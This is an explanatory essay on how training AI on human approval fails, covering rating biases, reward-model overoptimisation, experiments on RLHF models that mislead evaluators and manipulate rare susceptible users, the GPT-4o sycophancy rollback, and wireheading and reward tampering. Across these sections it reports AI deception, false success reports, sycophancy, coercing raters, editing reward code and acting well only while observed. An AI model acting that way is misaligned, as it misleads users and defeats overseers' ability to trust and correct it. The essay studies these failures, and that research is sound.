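Suppose people compare single moves and prefer the one that leaves the learner better placed for the future. Marklund and colleagues prove that standard reward learning then recovers each state's long-run value, up to a constant, and treats it as an immediate reward. With the numbers above, and the common state set to 0, the rewards are as follows.

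| State | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 16.8 |
| Terminal goal | 20 | 18.9 |

People rightly see the instrumental goal as a good place, since the prize is one step away. But the learner now gets a reward of 16.8 per step for staying there and only about 2.1 per step for going round the cycle, so it stays there forever and people get −1 at every step.

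Even partial confusion can keep the learner at the instrumental goal. In this example, a reward made up of 87% true reward and 13% long-run value is enough. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of confusion has the same result if the prize is large enough and the wait is long enough.

They expect trouble in other settings where the best state is hard to revisit and a promising but unrewarding one is easy to revisit. Their hypothetical example is an AI therapist for obsessive compulsive disorder that asks patients to resist a compulsion for longer and longer periods. A cured patient leaves and brings the system no more reward. If the reward includes credit for early progress, the system could keep asking patients to resist for one minute and never work up to a cure. The theorem covers only the three-state example, but an agent trained on human feedback got stuck on a ladder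 in an Atari game in much the same way.

The error also depends on what people are judging. Marklund and colleagues cite Knox and colleagues (2024) on feedback that measures how much worse an action is than the best one. Maximising the exact measure leads to the right policy. In the three-state example, staying at the instrumental goal would score about −2.1 per step and moving on would score 0. But when Knox and colleagues used learned approximations of the measure as the reward, learners did poorly in a set of test environments.

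### Confidence and agreement

A rater who can't tell whether an answer is right has to rely on signs that usually accompany right answers, such as a confident tone, fluent prose and a list of references. This is reasonable with human experts, who tend to sound surer about things they know, but a language model can produce the tone without the knowledge. References are also hard to verify quickly, since a rater with three minutes can't check that all six citations in an answer support it.

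Raters also have false beliefs, and an answer that corrects one looks wrong to them. If 60% of raters believe a myth and everyone picks the answer that matches their belief, the answer repeating the myth is chosen in 60% of comparisons. The reward model then scores that answer about 0.4 points higher than the correct one, and hiring more raters with the same beliefs only makes the estimate of that gap more precise.

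Some answers get high ratings because people feel they ought to approve of them. A reader of the dialogue between Tyre and Wentworth suggested asking people the most that society should spend to save one child from leukaemia, and predicted that most would say there is no limit. No hospital could work on that principle, because unlimited spending on one patient would leave no money for the others.

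### One score for many people

Suppose 60% of raters strongly prefer long answers, 40% strongly prefer short ones, and each rater picks the kind they prefer 88% of the time. Long answers then win about 58% of comparisons, so the reward model scores them about 0.3 points higher. It would learn the same difference if everyone slightly preferred long answers. A policy that maximises the score gives everyone long answers, including the 40% who strongly prefer short ones.

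Counting choices also loses information about how much each person has at stake. If nine diners in ten like peanut sauce and the tenth has a dangerous allergy to it, peanut sauce wins 90% of comparisons and gets a lead of 2.2 points. The allergic diner's choice counts as much as any other, even though the sauce could seriously harm that diner and the others would hardly miss it.

Lang's post nevertheless calls the assumption that raters share one set of values "somewhat reasonable", because companies probably train them to follow the same written guidelines. That training would make the scores more consistent, but it wouldn't make them match what users want unless the guidelines already did.

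### Would maximising biased ratings be fatal?

*AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, draws a much more alarming conclusion from these errors. It was written by Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), its publisher. Item 20 says that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". The best explanation of their ratings therefore predicts the errors too, so a learner that models the ratings accurately will misrepresent what people want. Yudkowsky concludes that an AI that learned and maximised the ratings perfectly would kill the people who give them.

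Tyre accepted that a reward model would be wrong in places and that people would lose something there, but he didn't see why a small, predictable error should be catastrophic. Wentworth replied that the word "bias" misleadingly suggests that ratings are only slightly off. In his view, an approximation is safe if it is accurate everywhere, but human ratings are wildly wrong in many situations.

Simple arithmetic supports the first half of that reply. If no rating is wrong by more than half a point, the top-rated plan is at most one point worse than the best plan. The hidden vase does damage because its rating is wrong by 7 points. In the three-state example, even the 13% mixture sets the reward for the instrumental goal more than 2 points too high, while the best possible average is only 1.12. An error can therefore be small compared with the final reward but large compared with what the learner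 can get per step.

Tyre then asked whether enough data could rule out the large errors. With a trillion examples of happy lives, from picnics to hard work on a project, a capable system might learn a concept of happiness that was right in every important respect, even if it was imprecise in borderline cases. Wentworth agreed that the system would probably learn this concept. But it would also learn to predict ratings, and whenever the two differed in training, pursuing the ratings would get more reward. He therefore expected training to produce a system that pursued ratings and would eventually try to control how people produced them.

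Tyre objected that training would surely punish any attempt to seize the raters, and that a system might learn not to hurt people long before it understood how the ratings worked. Wentworth answered that a system which understood its training well enough could behave well in a simulation, where real raters were watching, and still seize the raters once it was outside. Tyre came to see the argument as a good guess about superintelligent systems, but expected reality to be stranger than either of them had predicted.

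As Wentworth stressed, item 20 is about what happens if a system optimises hard for ratings, and leaves open whether training on ratings produces such a system. Regular errors in ratings don't by themselves imply that anyone dies. An owner who overrates the smell of bleach, for example, gets a dirtier kitchen. The result is fatal only if some outcome that kills people also gets the highest rating, and the system can find that outcome, can bring it about and aims to do so. One reader of the dialogue thought that the more hopeful arguments made sense for systems trained like ChatGPT, but not for much stronger optimisers. That seems a fair account of the disagreement, since Yudkowsky's claim depends heavily on the word "perfectly".

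### Where raters can check the work

For many everyday tasks, raters can see nearly everything that matters. Someone who asks for a shorter version of a paragraph can read both versions, so the result about random mistakes nearly applies. Even when raters see less, developers may be able to correct for it if they know what a rater believed when she gave a rating, because they can then try to work out the values behind it.

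Lang and colleagues tested this idea in four small cases with a simulated rater whose beliefs they knew. Ordinary RLHF chose the wrong policy in all four. The corrected method chose the right one in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. They also proved that if the ratings contain enough information to determine the true values, small mistakes about the rater's beliefs cause only small mistakes about those values.

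Often the ratings don't contain enough information. From the owner's 9 for a quiet, tidy room, a developer can infer only that ⅞ of the value of an unbroken vase plus ⅛ of the value of a hidden breakage equals 9. Values of 10 and 2 fit, but so do 8 and 16, and a learner that adopted the second pair would have an even stronger incentive to hide breakages. More ratings of quiet, tidy rooms would only repeat the same equation. To separate the two values, the owner has to find some hidden pieces and rate that evening knowing what happened.

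Such checks can also remove the incentive to hide anything, if she makes enough of them. Suppose the owner searches the rubbish on random evenings, always finds any hidden pieces, and enters 0 when she does. Hiding still gets a higher score on average unless she searches on more than 56% of evenings, because an undetected breakage gets 9 and an honest report only 4. If she could enter −41 instead of 0, searching on just over 10% of evenings would be enough.

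Searching the rubbish reveals a broken vase, but not a harm that appears years later or a mistake that every available expert shares. More ratings of the usual kind wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the owner's average rating rose from 8.5 to 9.45 with the tours and the hidden pieces, even though she became worse off.

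## What has happened when models were trained on approval?

In the vase example, the owner's ratings rose while her household got worse. Something similar happened in 2017, when OpenAI and DeepMind asked people which of two video clips showed the better attempt at grasping an object, and used their answers to train a simulated robot hand. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes how the robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, where it looked as if it had a grip. The raters answered honestly, but they couldn't judge depth well from the clips. The researchers fixed this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made distances easier to judge.

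The hand was an exception in a largely successful project. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had people compare clips one or two seconds long, fitted a reward model to their choices and trained agents on its scores. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents that learned from 700 comparisons did nearly as well as agents that received the true reward. In the driving game Enduro, human feedback worked better than the game's own score because raters approved of any progress towards passing another car. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

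The team also produced a failure in which the labels were always right. They trained an agent to play Pong, a video game in which each player tries to hit a ball past the other. A program that followed the game's true score made the comparisons, but only on clips from the start of training, when the agent could barely play. As a result, the reward model captured only part of the goal. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it repeated the same rally endlessly. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the agent learns.

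The robot hand benefited from a mistake by the raters, while the Pong agent benefited from a mistake by the reward model. Reward models' mistakes are much easier to study, and researchers have measured them in more detail.

### Measuring overoptimisation with a "gold" model

To find out when training starts to do harm, researchers need to know the true quality of many answers from every stage of training. Asking people to judge them would be very expensive, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a model instead.

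They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which OpenAI had built for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and treated its scores as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the preferred one. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels to serve as proxies. The researchers then optimised a language model against a proxy while the gold model scored the results. In the terms used so far, the gold score is V and the proxy's score is U.

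They optimised with reinforcement learning and with *best-of-n* sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is selected. In both cases they measured how far the outputs had moved from those of the starting model by d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing the best of 1,000 answers gives a divergence of about 5.9 and a d of about 2.4.

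The gold score rose and then fell. Its gain over the starting model, R, closely followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants α and β differ between the two methods. Roughly, α measures how much each unit of distance improves the answers at first, and β measures how quickly the improvement wears off. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

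Each curve peaks where its slope is zero, which is at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. The gain falls back to zero at twice the peak distance for best-of-n and at about 2.7 times the peak distance for reinforcement learning. Doubling the distance with best-of-n can take far more than twice as many answers. If the gain peaked at 1,000 answers, the formula would put its return to zero at about 50 billion. Reinforcement learning can move much further from the starting model because each step starts from the policy that the previous step produced.

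Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked higher and at a greater distance. More comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation because it started from a higher score, but the gold score peaked at almost the same distance for models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. This doesn't support the worry that a more capable learner overoptimises sooner, though two sizes are little evidence, and Gao and colleagues thought neither model was powerful enough to manipulate a proxy deliberately.

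The KL penalty made the gold score level off earlier, but at any given distance, training with the penalty produced no better gold score than training without it. In this experiment, the penalty worked like stopping training early, which prevents damage only if developers know roughly where the gold score peaks. Gao and colleagues warned that the result might depend on their training settings.

If the proxy were the truth plus independent, normally distributed noise, the gold score would have kept rising, as it did with the thousand dinners. Gao and colleagues attribute its fall mainly to the extremal variant of Goodhart's law. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the reward model's training data, so the model gives them higher scores, and optimisation then produces answers longer than any in the data.

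The experiment is designed to exclude human error, since the gold model's labels are correct by definition. The curves therefore describe how a reward model fails to predict its raters' judgments, and they would look the same however often those judgments were wrong.

### Later measurements

The 2022 measurements used models in the GPT-3 family, which are weak by today's standards. Researchers have since repeated the basic experiment with other methods and newer models. They have usually found that optimisation stops helping beyond some point, though going further does not always make the results worse.

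Some newer methods train a language model directly on people's comparisons, with no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that the curve found for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods, using GPT-4's judgments as a stand-in for true quality. Correcting for answer length, since raters tend to favor longer answers, did not remove the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

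Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how much more comparison data would help. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on anything from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and then selected the best of up to 8,192 answers. In their theory, the achievable gain grows roughly as

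$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. If K is much smaller than log M, the developer wastes some of what the data could teach. If it is much larger, the extra optimisation has no information to guide it and may exploit the proxy's errors.

The law implies steeply diminishing returns. When data is the limit, the gain grows with the square root of log M, so doubling it requires raising M, the number of comparisons, to its fourth power. A developer with 1,000 comparisons would need a trillion. For the smallest proxies, growth in proportion to log M fitted the results about equally well, and under that law a million comparisons would be enough. The general pattern held even when random noise reversed about a third of the labels. Collecting more comparisons would reduce the effect of random noise, but it would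 not correct human raters' consistent mistakes.

The most dramatic recent curve comes from a very small test of 60 tasks in *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026). Each task was to find a short program that turned given inputs into given outputs. A program's true score was the share of outputs it got right. The proxy was a simple statistical model that scored programs by the instructions they contained, without running them.

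A program picked at random scored 0.08 on average. When the researchers selected by running the programs, the best of 2,048 scored 0.83. When they selected with the proxy, the true score peaked at about 512 programs and fell to 0.10 at 2,048, even though the score the proxy gave kept rising.

This fall is much sharper than the one Gao and colleagues measured. Their best-of-n formula, with a peak at 512, would leave about 98% of the maximum gain at 2,048. The small size of the test may explain some of the difference. When Reddy M and Karmakar repeated it with about ten billion possible programs, the weak proxy's true score levelled off without a significant decline. Selections made with a stronger proxy kept improving up to the best of 4,096. Too much selection can therefore destroy nearly all the gain, but this doesn't always happen, even with a poor proxy.

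Reinforcement learning did more damage in the same project. The researchers trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to write Python programs, using a deliberately simple, fixed reward model. Over 400 steps, the average score from the reward model rose from 0.44 to 0.62. The true score, measured by running the programs against tests, rose to 0.62 and then fell to 0.06 as the answers shrank to about 17 tokens (words or pieces of words).

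The same model finished with a true score of 0.46 when its reward came from the tests themselves. When the researchers updated the reward model every 25 steps with test results for a tenth of the recent answers, it finished at 0.40, which fits the earlier lesson from Pong. But these figures come from a single run of each setup, and a program determined the true score in all of them.

### Convincing people of wrong answers

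Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had people judge models before and after training. They chose tasks with known answers to measure approval and correctness separately.

In the first task, a model answered a question on a passage of about 5,000 tokens by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The 35 evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the second task, a model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to check it. They could run it and write their own tests. The evaluators earned more for correct judgments.

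Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model separately with two reward models. One had learned from people's evaluations of similar arguments, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. They had too little human data for programming, so they rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests available, which imitated the simple checks that the students tended to make.

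In all three cases, people approved of the trained model's work more often, but the work was barely more correct. The table gives the results, with rises in percentage points. The last column covers only questions that both the original and the trained model got wrong.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|---|
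| Questions, evaluations of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training on the evaluations of similar arguments, the question-answering model misled people so often that they did worse than chance. It had become better at making up statistics, selecting quotations and keeping an argument consistent. Before this training, the model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which revealed the mistake.

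After training, the programming model wrote code that was harder to read and avoided the errors people look for first. In one example, its program passed only 27% of the full set of tests, compared with 58% for the original model's program. But the trained model's program passed every test the evaluators wrote, while the original's usually failed the first one. The student evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so carelessness does not explain the result.

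Wen and colleagues also ran a control in which they rewarded models for answers that were actually correct. These models gave more correct answers and misled people far less often when they were wrong. The difference therefore came from a reward that could be high for wrong answers, not from reinforcement learning itself.

This is the strongest evidence so far that training on approval can make approval less informative, because it combines real evaluators, known correct answers and a comparison with a better reward. The programming result is a less direct test, since the reward didn't include human preferences. All the models had about 7 billion parameters. The time limits also mattered, since a reader with an hour for each passage would presumably have caught more of the invented evidence. But companies that collect ratings from the public can't expect people to read carefully for an hour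 before each rating.

### Learning which users to mislead

Paid raters are expensive, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are free and may reflect how much people like the product. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what could happen if developers trained directly on such ratings. For ethical and practical reasons, they simulated the users with other language models.

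The experiment started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with safety training that behaved well in almost all the test conversations. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, received thumbs up or down, and trained on the best and worst conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the model had to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see this. Admitting the error brought bad ratings, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, simulated users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence rated the model highly for encouraging them, and it learned to do so.

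Few real users would reward encouragement to harm themselves or others, so Williams and colleagues reduced the share of users who did to 2%. The other 98% gave good ratings for good advice. The model still learned to encourage the 2% to harm themselves or others, while giving the rest appropriate answers.

A model that gave everyone the same harmful answer would please only 2% of users and lose the approval of the other 98%. But the simulated users came with short descriptions that hinted at traits such as gullibility or independence, and the model could use these hints to please the 2% without displeasing anyone else. Targeting also appeared when the descriptions didn't call the susceptible users gullible. Paid raters are usually safer in this respect, because the model has no information about the individual rater and can exploit only weaknesses that are common among raters.

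Ordinary tests could easily miss such behaviour. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Two attempts to prevent the harm had mixed results. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the model's test scores but did little to stop the harmful advice. When another model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped falsely claiming success but began to talk users out of the trip, for instance by questioning whether they wanted to go to New York in such weather.

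The researchers designed the simulated users who rewarded harmful answers, so the simulation can't show how common such users are, but it does show that a fairly simple training method can find them even when they are rare. Williams and colleagues also tried longer conversations of up to ten exchanges, where one might expect more elaborate manipulation, but training was too unstable to produce significantly more harm.

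### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A few months later, OpenAI did train a widely used model partly on its users' ratings. The model was GPT-4o, part of ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI released the update from Thursday, April 24, to Friday, April 25, 2025. The new version flattered people and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also tended towards "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". By Sunday, the company could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

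OpenAI published two explanations. In the shorter one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. In the fuller account, dated May 2, it described several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. The update also added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users.

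OpenAI thought the changes together weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had "likely" amplified the shift towards sycophancy. Memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a general effect. It called this an early assessment and thought each change might have contributed.

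A moderate change in the reward can reverse a model's behaviour. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.3 points above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 0.5 points higher. If the thumbs signal makes up 20% of the total reward, the honest answer leads by 0.8 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.14 points. If it makes up 40%, the flattering answer leads by 0.02. The two answers tie at 37.5%. Two small increases in the weight of approval could therefore each be harmless alone but together make the total reward favour flattery.

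OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they didn't name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI gave the positive results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

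The trial with users was a weak check on a model trained to please users. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs ratings, users' side-by-side comparisons of answers, and usage. An update that won more approval by flattering people would tend to do well in the ratings and comparisons, and perhaps increase usage too. The testers' unease was the most useful warning because it didn't depend on whether users were pleased.

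After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials looked good. It also planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That might reduce flattery that people later regret, but long-term satisfaction is still a form of approval.

Unlike the experiments, this episode involved real users and a commercial product, but it is weaker evidence about what caused the flattery. OpenAI published no comparison between the update and an otherwise identical version without the thumbs signal, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the flattery came from that signal. The episode is clearer evidence against using approval to test a model, since OpenAI gave users' positive reactions as its reason for releasing the update.

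### Do people reward flattery, and is that where it comes from?

Other sycophantic models have also appealed to users. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) compared how people responded to sycophantic and non-sycophantic models when dealing with conflicts with other people. In two of its studies, participants rated the sycophantic model's answers as better, trusted the model more and said they were more likely to use it again. They also became less willing to take steps to repair the conflict.

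One possible reason is that the sycophantic model's answers were significantly less likely to mention the other person involved or to consider their point of view. A participant could enjoy the conversation and rate it highly without ever learning what it had left out. The ratings were sincere, but a developer who used them as a reward would push the model towards advice that made people less likely to make up with each other. *Science* published the research in March 2026.

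These experiments changed the model and measured the effect on people. They show that people's approval can favour sycophancy, but not that training on approval made any particular model sycophantic. A language model might also learn to agree with people during *pretraining*, when it first learns to predict enormous amounts of text. People often agree politely in conversation, so a model that continues a conversation plausibly will often agree too.

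It is still uncertain how much of the sycophancy found in language models comes from pretraining and how much from reinforcement learning. Williams and colleagues noted in 2024 that earlier studies had not settled this, and their own experiment with political questions shows why it is hard to settle. The model often agreed with users before they trained it on simulated ratings, and agreed more afterwards, even with extreme views. The ratings caused the increase, but the starting model had already gone through safety training as well as pretraining, so its initial level of agreement can't be attributed to pretraining alone.

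Replacing human raters with AI raters would not necessarily help. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that the learner is then optimising another model's approximation of human values, and can exploit that model's biases and blind spots. An AI rater that learned from people who preferred agreeable answers could pass that preference on to every model trained on its ratings.

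A developer could measure how much training on approval makes a model agree with users who are wrong by training two copies of it, one with user ratings in the reward and one without, and comparing how often each agrees with them. Wen and colleagues came close to this design with their control trained on true correctness, and found that the reward had a large effect on how often people believed wrong answers. But advice about a quarrel with a friend has no answer key, so a developer would first have to decide what good advice is without relying on whether the user liked it.

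## What is wireheading, and why would a reward maximiser do it?

The science fiction writer Larry Niven coined the word "wirehead" in a 1969 novella in which a man has apparently starved to death while a plug in his head fed current to the pleasure centre of his brain. AI researchers borrowed the word for machines that get reward by tampering with whatever produces it. Unlike a model that flatters users to get a thumbs-up, a machine that controls its own reward can get reward without anyone's approval.

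### What the rats did

Niven's idea had a real precedent. Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, reported that rats with an electrode in the brain would press a lever repeatedly just for a brief pulse of current. They had found the effect by accident. In a 1956 article quoted in HedWeb's *James Olds*, Olds recalled that one electrode missed its target and the rat kept returning to the corner where it had received a shock. According to *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*, no one confirmed exactly where the electrode's tip had landed.

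Olds and Milner (1954) reported that stimulating the septal area, a region in the middle of the brain, gave them "extreme" control over the rats' behaviour. Their experiment was too short to show that the rats pressed the lever until they forgot to eat and sleep, though this is the popular version of the story, and *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) repeats it, citing the 1954 paper. A rat had three hours with the current on and half an hour with it off, as NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* explains.

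Later work supports parts of the story. Olds's 1956 article describes a rat that had gone 24 hours without food. The researchers put it on a T-shaped platform with mash at both ends and gave it current halfway along one arm. It always stopped there and never reached the food. But the rats did sleep. When the researchers switched off the current, one pressed the lever about seven more times and dozed off.

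How much a rat stimulated itself depended heavily on the electrode's position. Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, describes a rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus that pressed the lever more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. Rats with electrodes further forward eventually became satiated. One with an electrode in the septal area pressed 1,000 times an hour in daily one-hour sessions, but only 1,000 times in 24 hours when it had the lever all day.

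The starvation comes from other experiments. Routtenberg and Lindy (1965), in *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*, studied how the chance to stimulate their own brains affected hungry rats' pressing for food. *Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation* refers to a series of studies in which rats chose stimulation over food even when this led to starvation. The rats in that paper's own experiment received continuous stimulation for up to six weeks without having to press anything. They lost weight at first, but their weight stabilised within three weeks and then rose. This suggests that the earlier rats starved because they kept choosing stimulation, though the experiments also used different patterns of current.

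The rats needed researchers to install the wire and provide the lever, but the argument about AI concerns a machine that could discover on its own that it has something like a lever and plan how to reach it.

### Dewey's argument

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, argues that highly intelligent reinforcement learners would often work at cross-purposes to people. The argument has three premises:

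1. A reward maximiser ranks possible futures only by the reward they contain.
2. Human goals therefore matter to it only as means, when serving them brings reward.
3. A capable enough learner will at some point be able to get more reward, or get it more surely, without serving those goals.

So the learner will then stop serving its owner's preferences, and will act against them if that brings more reward. It places equal value on a future in which its owner is delighted and one in which it enters the ratings itself, if the ratings are the same.

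The first premise is a definition, and the second follows from it. The third depends on the circumstances, as the household robot shows. Suppose honest work earns an 8 every evening, while entering its own rating earns a 10. After each evening of cheating, there is a chance q that the owner finds out and switches the robot off for good. With a discount factor of 0.9 per day, honest work is worth 80 in total, and cheating is worth

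$$\frac{10}{1-0.9\,(1-q)}$$

This comes to about 53 if the chance of discovery is 10%, and about 92 if it is 1%. The two plans are equal when the chance is about 2.8%. A robot that is bad at hiding its cheating will therefore cook and clean faithfully, and one that gets better at hiding it will switch to cheating, even though its goal hasn't changed. The owner can learn very little from the good dinners before the switch about how the robot will behave after it.

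Yudkowsky made a similar argument before Dewey, according to GreaterWrong's *Delusion Box*. It was about AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal reinforcement learner that no real computer could run. He argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel instead of doing what its users were trying to train it to do. Both arguments are about learners that maximise reward by definition, and they leave open whether training produces such learners.

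### Where a learner can interfere

The most direct target is the reward function, the program that turns information about the world into a number. Everitt and colleagues point to a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code through a particular sequence of moves. A capable agent could in principle use it to set its own score. They also imagine a machine that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and works out how to write its own update, replacing its reward function with one that always gives the maximum. The household robot could do the same by editing the lines of code that copy the owner's rating into memory.

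Alternatively, the learner can leave the program alone and change the information the program receives. If the robot's reward came from a camera that measured how clean the floor was, the robot could hold a photograph of a clean floor in front of the lens. The program would run as its designers wrote it and return a high number for a dirty room.

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) study an extreme case in which agents modelled on AIXI have a "delusion box", a device that lets them choose their own inputs. They compare four kinds of agent, which seek reward, a goal, accurate predictions or knowledge. A reinforcement learner's utility depends only on its inputs (LessWrong, *delusion box*), so it would use the box to show itself the maximum reward whatever happened outside. A goal-seeking agent can fake the observation it is meant to reach, and a prediction-seeking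 agent can choose inputs that are trivial to predict. Only the knowledge-seeking agent behaved completely as expected, because inputs it chose itself would teach it nothing about the world.

The box shows that a better reward function would not be enough to prevent wireheading. Even a function that scored every true description of the world perfectly would give the wrong reward if the learner supplied a false description.

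The person who gives the feedback is a third target. Everitt and colleagues use "wireheading" for interference with the reward program or its output, and "feedback tampering" for interference with the feedback that trains or updates it. Other writers use "wireheading" for both. The distinction matters less when people's ratings are the reward, because the person then takes the place of the reward program.

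### The rater as part of the machinery

The household robot's reward depends on what its owner notices, how she feels and what rating she dares to enter. Flattery can raise a rating without improving the house. Deception, such as hiding the broken vase, changes what she believes. Pressure may take longer but can also raise her ratings. Suppose the robot uses food to train its owner, much as she uses ratings to train it, by burning dinner whenever the previous evening's rating was below 9. The first burnt dinner earns a 3, and she soon learns that a 9 brings a decent meal the next day. If she gives a 9 every evening after that, the robot's total is 3 + 81 = 84, compared with 80 for honest work.

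Coercion works the same way, since an owner who fears what the robot will do if she enters a 2 has a reason to enter a 10. If the robot can enter the number itself, she affects its reward mainly because she might stop it from cheating.

Better security changes which method of raising the rating is easiest. If the tablet accepts only the owner's fingerprint, editing the rating becomes harder, but frightening or flattering her is as easy as before. A programmer can fix a bug in the tablet but can't remove the owner's wish to be liked or her fear of being hurt.

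A system can interfere with its reward in this way without planning to. Everitt and colleagues mention a hypothesis that social media algorithms change users' emotional state to get more "likes". If that is true, and the algorithms' intended task is to provide useful content, they are already tampering with their reward. An algorithm could acquire this habit without representing anyone's emotions, because posts that upset people happened to get more likes. The simulated users in Williams and colleagues' experiment had a similar effect on a language model within a few rounds of training.

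It is still hard to say what counts as interference, since every good meal also changes the owner's mood. Everitt and colleagues start from the conditions that designers assume when they use a reward function, such as that the learner will not touch its code. They define tampering as influencing the reward function by making one of those conditions fail. For the household robot, the conditions might be that the owner enters every rating herself, is sober and isn't afraid. Hiding the vase counts as tampering if the conditions also include that the robot never conceals damage, and otherwise only as gaming the rating.

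This definition makes tampering depend partly on the designers' expectations. The learner's total doesn't depend on them, so a 10 for good cooking and a 10 from a frightened owner add the same amount.

### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues show the problem in a small game on a grid. The learner pushes rocks and diamonds by walking into them. The user wants diamonds in a goal area and no rocks. Two other tiles hold the *reward parameters*, which determine how much each kind of object is worth. At every step, the learner receives

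$$R=\theta_{\text{diamond}}\times(\text{diamonds in goal area})+\theta_{\text{rock}}\times(\text{rocks in goal area})$$

Each parameter is either +1 or −1, and stepping on its tile reverses the sign. The user intends +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, and stepping on the user's tile sets both parameters to these values. Both start with the wrong sign, as if a programmer had made a mistake, and the user corrects them only if the learner steps on the user's tile.

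The grid has one diamond and two rocks. The table gives the best collection for each setting, the reward the learner observes at each step once the objects are in place, and the reward the user intended.

| Setting | What the learner collects | Observed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left as at the start (diamond −1, rock +1) | Two rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Corrected by the user (diamond +1, rock −1) | One diamond | 1 | 1 |
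| Altered by the learner (both +1) | Everything | 3 | −1 |

An optimal reward maximiser chooses the last row. It steps once on the diamond tile, which changes the diamond parameter from −1 to +1, and then pushes all three objects into the goal area. The observed reward is 1 + 2 = 3, but the intended reward is 1 − 2 = −1. Visiting the user first wouldn't prevent this, because the learner could reverse the rock parameter afterwards.

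Even a learner with a perfect model of the user's wishes would make the same choice in this game, because its total reward doesn't depend on those wishes.

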